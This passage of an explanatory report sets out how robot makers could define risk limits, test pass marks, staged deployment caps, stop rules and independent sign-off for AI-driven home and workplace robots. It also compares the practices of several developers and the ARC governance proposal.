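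A third test, from British safety law, requires a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It must keep adding protective measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. If a $5 lid on each of 10,000 robots would prevent ten serious scalds a year, the lids cost $5,000 per scald prevented in the first year alone, so the maker has to supply them. If an $800 damper on each robot would prevent one broken wrist over the life of the fleet, the dampers cost $8 million for that one injury, so the maker may leave them out. The person who breaks a wrist bears the remaining risk. The maker also does the calculation, and it has a reason to overstate the cost because it would have to pay for the measure.

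Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, combines this duty with a fixed limit. Its guidance treats a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as about the most that an industrial activity should impose on members of the public, and a risk below one in a million as needing little further reduction. Between those figures, the company has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A robot maker could sensibly take the same approach to serious injuries, and use parity as an extra check where a baseline exists.

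The maker then has to turn the limit into something it can test. Suppose it accepts one serious injury a year per 10,000 homes and allots a tenth of that to scalds from hot drinks, or one serious scald a year per 100,000 homes. If the robot delivers three hot drinks a day in each home, that allows one serious scald in about 110 million deliveries, a rate too low for any maker to test directly.

If one in 1,000 drinks left within a child's reach causes a serious scald, the robot may leave a drink within reach no more than once in 110,000 deliveries. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 330,000 deliveries without a mistake. A lid that prevents 99% of those scalds would make testing more practical by raising the limit to one mistake in 1,100 deliveries. Showing that would take 3,300 deliveries without a mistake, which one robot could complete in 33 days at 100 a day. The maker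 also needs evidence for the assumed 99% and one-in-1,000 figures.

### Why severe hazards need their own pass marks

A combined score can make the more dangerous model look better. For example, Qwen3-32B was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but missed about three times as many hazards.

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs for governing robots, gives an example of an average that hides a weakness. An imaginary care-home robot is scored on eight abilities, with double weight for safety and for explaining its decisions. Its weighted average is 857, but it scores only 720 for generalisation, its ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. That is below the example's minimum of 750, so the robot gets only conditional approval. The average would have been a poor guide, because even a score of zero for generalisation would have left it at 785.

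The maker should set a separate pass mark for each severe hazard, stating the number of trials and the maximum number of failures. For example, it could require that the robot never hand a dangerous object to a child-sized dummy in 3,000 trials, which would limit the failure rate to about 0.1%. The maker should also publish its list of severe hazards before testing, so that it can't quietly drop the ones its robot fails.

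### An illustrative deployment ladder

As evidence of a robot's safety improves, its maker can increase exposure, meaning the hours, tasks or encounters in which the robot could harm someone. The steps below illustrate this for a wheeled robot that tidies and carries drinks in lidded mugs. No regulator has endorsed the numbers, and a different robot would need different ones.

| Step | Results needed to enter | Cap on exposure | Stop if | Evidence gained for the next step |
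|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | A complete hazard log and a stop button that works without the AI model | 5 robots, with nobody in reach while they move | A robot exceeds a speed or force limit | Contact forces, tipping tests and trials with dummies |
| Separated work area | Contact forces within limits; no failure in 3,000 protective stops | 20 robots, 20,000 hours | A robot leaves the area or a protective stop fails | How often parts fail, loads drop and robots tip over |
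| Shared workplace with trained staff | No tip-over in the last 10,000 hours; no missed person in 3,000 staged approaches | 50 robots, 50,000 hours | Someone needs medical treatment, or a robot fails to detect a person | How people behave near the robot, and how often it gets too close |
| Supervised homes | No drink within a child's reach in 3,300 deliveries; every severe-hazard pass mark met | 100 homes for six months, with one supervisor per robot | Someone needs medical treatment, or a supervisor steps in too late | How often supervisors have to prevent harm, by type of home |
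| Unsupervised homes | No severe danger that needed a supervisor in the last 30,000 hours | 1,000 homes for a year, for listed tasks only | A serious injury, or more near misses than the limit allows | Injury and near-miss rates for deciding on a larger release |

The workplace steps give the maker good evidence about motors, brakes and batteries but almost none about risks to toddlers, so the results needed to enter homes come mainly from staged tests. Even then, the first homes should have only adults living in them, and the maker should treat families with small children as a separate release with its own tests.

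If 100 homes each have a robot that works four hours a day, the robots will need about 72,000 hours of supervision in six months. At $30 an hour, that would cost more than $2 million. A maker will be tempted to have each supervisor watch five robots, but then a clean record may only mean that the supervisors missed incidents.

The last cap matters because a robot could run for 30,000 hours without creating a severe danger even if its true rate were as high as one per 10,000 hours. In 1,000 homes, the robots would work about 1.5 million hours a year and could create up to 146 severe dangers. If one in 100 led to a serious injury, that would mean one or two people hurt a year, or about 146 if the robots were in 100,000 homes.

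The rule of three also gives a simple way to choose how fast to expand. After H hours without a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as 3/H. If the robots then work k times as many hours again, the expected number of serious injuries could be as high as:

(3/H) × kH = 3k

A maker risks about three serious injuries if its fleet next works as many hours as it has already completed, and about 30 if the fleet works ten times that many. If three is too many, the maker needs stronger evidence from design or near misses before it expands deployment at all.

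### Making a stop possible

Some events, such as a failed protective stop, should block a release even if they happen only once. For more common events, the maker needs to count how often they happen. Suppose the limit is one hot drink left within a child's reach per 1,000 hours. Over 3,000 hours, a robot exactly at the limit would leave three on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. So the maker could pause the release if the count reaches seven. Checking the running total every week makes false alarms more likely, but an unnecessary pause does less harm than a scald.

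Someone also needs the authority and the means to stop the release without the sales department's approval. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on physical AI, point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make this faster but would create security and privacy risks. A maker shouldn't deploy more robots than it can stop within a few days, including robots whose owners have turned off the Wi-Fi.

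Each robot also has to stop safely. Eide and Holt propose that it secure any held object, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait for help, always in that order. Getting out of trouble by luck instead counts against the robot. The maker should then wait to resume the release until it has found the cause, tested the repair and obtained agreement from someone outside the project.

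### What reopens a decision

A decision to deploy applies to a particular robot doing particular tasks for particular people. A new AI model, tool, task or type of user can undermine that decision. So can a near miss in which only luck prevented a serious injury. For example, if a toddler pulls a mug of tea over himself an hour after the robot put it down, he may escape a burn only because the tea has cooled. The maker should investigate that almost as thoroughly as it would investigate a scald.

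Repeating every test after every change would be slow, and makers would be tempted to skip retesting altogether. They can instead check whether the change could affect the cause or severity of each hazard in the hazard log, or the measures against it. If it could, or if nobody knows, they repeat the test for that hazard.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
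| New version of the AI model | All severe semantic hazards, handovers, needless refusals and requests for help | Battery tests, and limits that an unchanged safety computer enforces |
| New gripper or tool | Contact pressure, trapped fingers, dropped loads and every task that uses the tool | Battery tests, and person detection if the tool doesn't block a sensor |
| New task | Safe and hazardous versions of the task, with the objects and rooms it involves | Most tests of the robot's body |
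| New type of user | Contact limits, detection and every hazard that the person could reach or cause | Failure rates of motors and electronics |
| Serious near miss | The hazard involved, and other hazards that could have the same cause | Tests unrelated to the cause |

The AI model is the hardest case because nobody can reliably predict which of its behaviours an update will change, so the maker needs to run a core set of tests on every version. Ten robots could repeat the 3,300 drink deliveries in just over three days, which makes this feasible even with monthly updates. After the tests, the maker could send the update to 1% of its robots for a few weeks and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

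If an owner adopts a puppy, the robot's force limits may still be right, but it now has to detect a small animal behind its wheels and keep chocolate off low tables. The maker could have the robot ask before it continues, or have it detect the puppy and pause the affected tasks until the owner confirms the change. Without such a check, the owner has effectively changed the robot's operating domain, and nobody has decided whether it should still be used there.

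### What developers do now

Google DeepMind restricts its robot models by type. *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 for humanoids* (Salivio, 2026) reports that developers can use the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through Google's AI Studio, while the models that produce movements are for early-access partners. Google DeepMind limits its on-device vision-language-action (VLA) model to trusted testers. Restricting the movement models more tightly seems sensible, since a VLA moves the robot's arm directly, but a reasoning model can also cause harm by sending another model an instruction to pour bleach into a cup.

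Google DeepMind bans safety-critical uses, including those in healthcare and transport, and tells users of the reasoning model to exercise discretion before using it commercially or in public. These terms of use leave the decision to deploy to whoever builds the robot. A start-up could get access to the model without showing anyone fall-test results. According to the model card for the on-device VLA, the company tracked collision rates and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions during its safety tests, but the card doesn't include the results or a pass mark.

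Figure set clear pass marks for its trial in 30 homes, but they were for completing chores. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company fixed the scoring rules and set aside the test objects beforehand. To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute for each. If a person intervened for safety, the attempt counted as a failure. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports 237 successes in 420 attempts.

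Accounts of the trial don't give the number of the 183 failures that involved a safety intervention rather than a minor error, such as a badly folded towel. Figure could easily publish that number, which would be more useful to an assessor than the success rate. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that nobody has independently reviewed the results and that the robot isn't yet on sale to consumers.

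1X is moving into homes much faster. 1X (2026) said in April that robots from its new factory were going to its laboratory and to internal home testing, and that customer deliveries would follow later in the year. The factory can make 10,000 a year, and the company plans to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. If 10,000 NEOs each worked four hours a day, they would complete three million hours in 75 days. Those hours would provide excellent evidence about rare injuries, but the first customers would be taking the risk.

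Besides the ban on cooking, 1X has given NEO safety systems to stop it picking up heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Artificial Corner's newsletter article *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop*. If these work reliably, they remove several of the worst household hazards. But remote staff supervise only the sessions that an owner schedules, and NEO otherwise works on its own by default. Fortune (2026) says the robot sometimes falls over, and SMARTmania reports that it nearly fell in a press test while a person was controlling it to close a dishwasher.

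1X's specification page, *NEO*, lists a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. HIC combines how sharply a head accelerates in an impact with how long the acceleration lasts. The figure is well below the 700 that US crash tests commonly allow for a dummy of an average man (the limits for children are lower), but the page omits what hit the head, how fast the object was moving and what kind of person the dummy represented.

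The same page lists a top hand speed of 8 metres a second. Under the formula and chest figures used earlier for contact limits, an unpadded hand moving that fast would stay within the limit only if its effective mass were about 50 grams or less. Padding would help, and NEO presumably moves much more slowly near people. A buyer needs to know what enforces the lower speed and how often that safeguard fails.

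Factory deployments often begin under close control. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that BMW's pilot with the Figure 02 used extra barriers and partitions. Embodied AI has a person control its robot AIR at the start of each job, typically for up to a month, and keeps an operator on hand afterwards for unfamiliar situations. The company reports 98% reliability on a customer's cable-handling task, against a target of 90%, but that result came from a fixed two-armed system. Meeting such a target also does not show that a robot is safe, because it could still occasionally pinch someone's hand.

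| Developer | Stage of release | Published pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Company trials in 30 homes | The whole chore, with no human intervention for safety |
| Embodied AI | Tests with manufacturers | 90% reliability on one customer's task |
| 1X | Early-access orders for homes | None in its specification, which gives a head injury figure without a test method |
| Google DeepMind | Reasoning model open to developers, VLAs restricted | None in its model cards |

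The pass marks published by Figure and Embodied AI mainly concern task completion. In the material described here, none of the four developers states a maximum injury rate for release or how many dangerous acts would block a release.

### The ARC proposal

Eide and Holt's proposal, Autonomous Robotics Compliance, would use three layers to separate questions that makers tend to treat as one. The first layer tests whether the AI model respects physical safety rules, using a Google DeepMind benchmark. In the second, an independent body certifies the complete robot for a type of work, such as healthcare or logistics. The third authorises one robot to do one kind of task at one site. A robot could have permission to deliver meals in a care home but not to help residents stand up, even if it is physically able to do both.

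Site authorisation is the most useful part of the proposal, because a certificate can't account for a particular building's stairs or residents. The authorisation would also limit what the robot may do without supervision. A robot that physically assists people would always need a live supervisor, and one that learns on site would have less freedom than one with a fixed model. Experience in a care home wouldn't count towards permission to work in a private household.

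In the worked example, a meal-delivery robot starts under supervision. To gain more autonomy, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours at the site with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. That is too few hours to test such a strict limit. By the rule of three, a robot that needed no interventions in 400 hours could still have a true rate of 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. A robot that needed help twice as often as permitted would pass the 400-hour test about 41% of the time. Showing that a robot meets the limit would take 1,200 hours without an intervention.

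The limit for the AI model is looser. It could enter a trial near residents if it broke safety rules in fewer than 15% of test scenarios. That would improve on the models Jindal and colleagues tested in 2025, but safety would still depend heavily on the supervisor.

Eide and Holt also propose that a minor injury or near miss should automatically suspend the robot's permission, and that an injury needing treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, should revoke it. The strictness about injuries is reasonable. But suspending a robot after every near miss could backfire, because nurses who rely on it may stop reporting near misses. It would be better for a near miss to trigger automatic suspension only when luck alone prevented a serious injury, and for other near misses to count toward a limit.

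The proposal has no legal force and has not been peer reviewed. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as informed proposals, and Wybe Labs wrote two of the three layers, so it may benefit if others adopt them. In a care home, the site operator and a named responsible person would sign the authorisation. A household has no obvious equivalent, since few owners could judge a robot's test record. The robot's maker would probably have to check the home and take responsibility for the decision.

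### Delay, small pilots and self-assessment

Deployment gates can hurt the people who need robots most. Alt and colleagues say that such machines could give older and disabled people more independence. If a man is injured in a fall on the way to the toilet because nobody was there to steady him, his injury won't appear in any robot's accident record. The rule that physical help always needs a live supervisor could also make that help too expensive for him.

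The maker should count the injuries a robot prevents as well as those it causes. If a robot would prevent ten serious injuries from falls each year among 1,000 older users but cause two, delaying it by a year would result in eight more serious injuries. If those numbers were reversed, the delay would prevent eight. Nobody can tell which is true until the robot has worked in some homes, so the best response is to offer early places in supervised trials to the people with the most to gain, and to involve them in setting the risk limits. An informed adult may reasonably accept more risk for himself, but not for a visiting grandchild.

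People would probably lose little if current robots were deployed later. Fortune says a person controlled 1X's NEO robot in every task of a Wall Street Journal test, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says NEO probably can't do a task longer than 30 seconds on its own. BGR also reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, described the first deliveries as experimental. According to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, he says buyers accept a "social contract" under which they supply data to improve the robot, but their guests haven't agreed to this.

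Critics can also rightly say that pilots are too small to find rare dangers. Even if nobody was seriously injured in the 1,250 hours of BMW's pilot, the true rate of serious injury could have been as high as one every 417 hours. The barriers make that figure even less relevant to a home. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects makers to fix frequent failures because nobody would buy robots that often fail. It worries more about models that do well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm in use.

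A pilot is still worthwhile because it reveals common problems and near misses while few people are exposed. It can also correct the maker's assumptions about things like how often children run in front of the robot. The cap limits the damage from whatever the pilot missed. If a danger could kill someone without any near misses beforehand, more pilot hours won't help much, so the maker has to remove the danger or ban the task.

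The most serious objection is that developers would judge their own results. A company that needs sales may choose easy tests, explain away a failure or overrule its safety staff. Figure's former head of product safety alleges that the company fired him after he raised warnings, but Figure denies the allegation. The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that we shouldn't expect robotics companies to fill the gap in safety research on their own, since chatbot companies haven't prevented many of the harms linked to their products.

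Independent sign-off is the best remedy, at least before a robot enters homes and again before it works there unsupervised. The reviewer needs the raw test records, including the failures, and should run some private tests. The company must not be able to ship the robot if the reviewer refuses. A reviewer who depends on the maker for repeat business may be too lenient, so a regulator or insurer could choose the reviewer while the maker pays. Eide and Holt leave open who would accredit reviewers, and few people may be qualified to assess both a humanoid's balance and an AI model's judgement. Until there are enough qualified reviewers, a maker can publish its pass marks, its results and the name of the person who approved the release.
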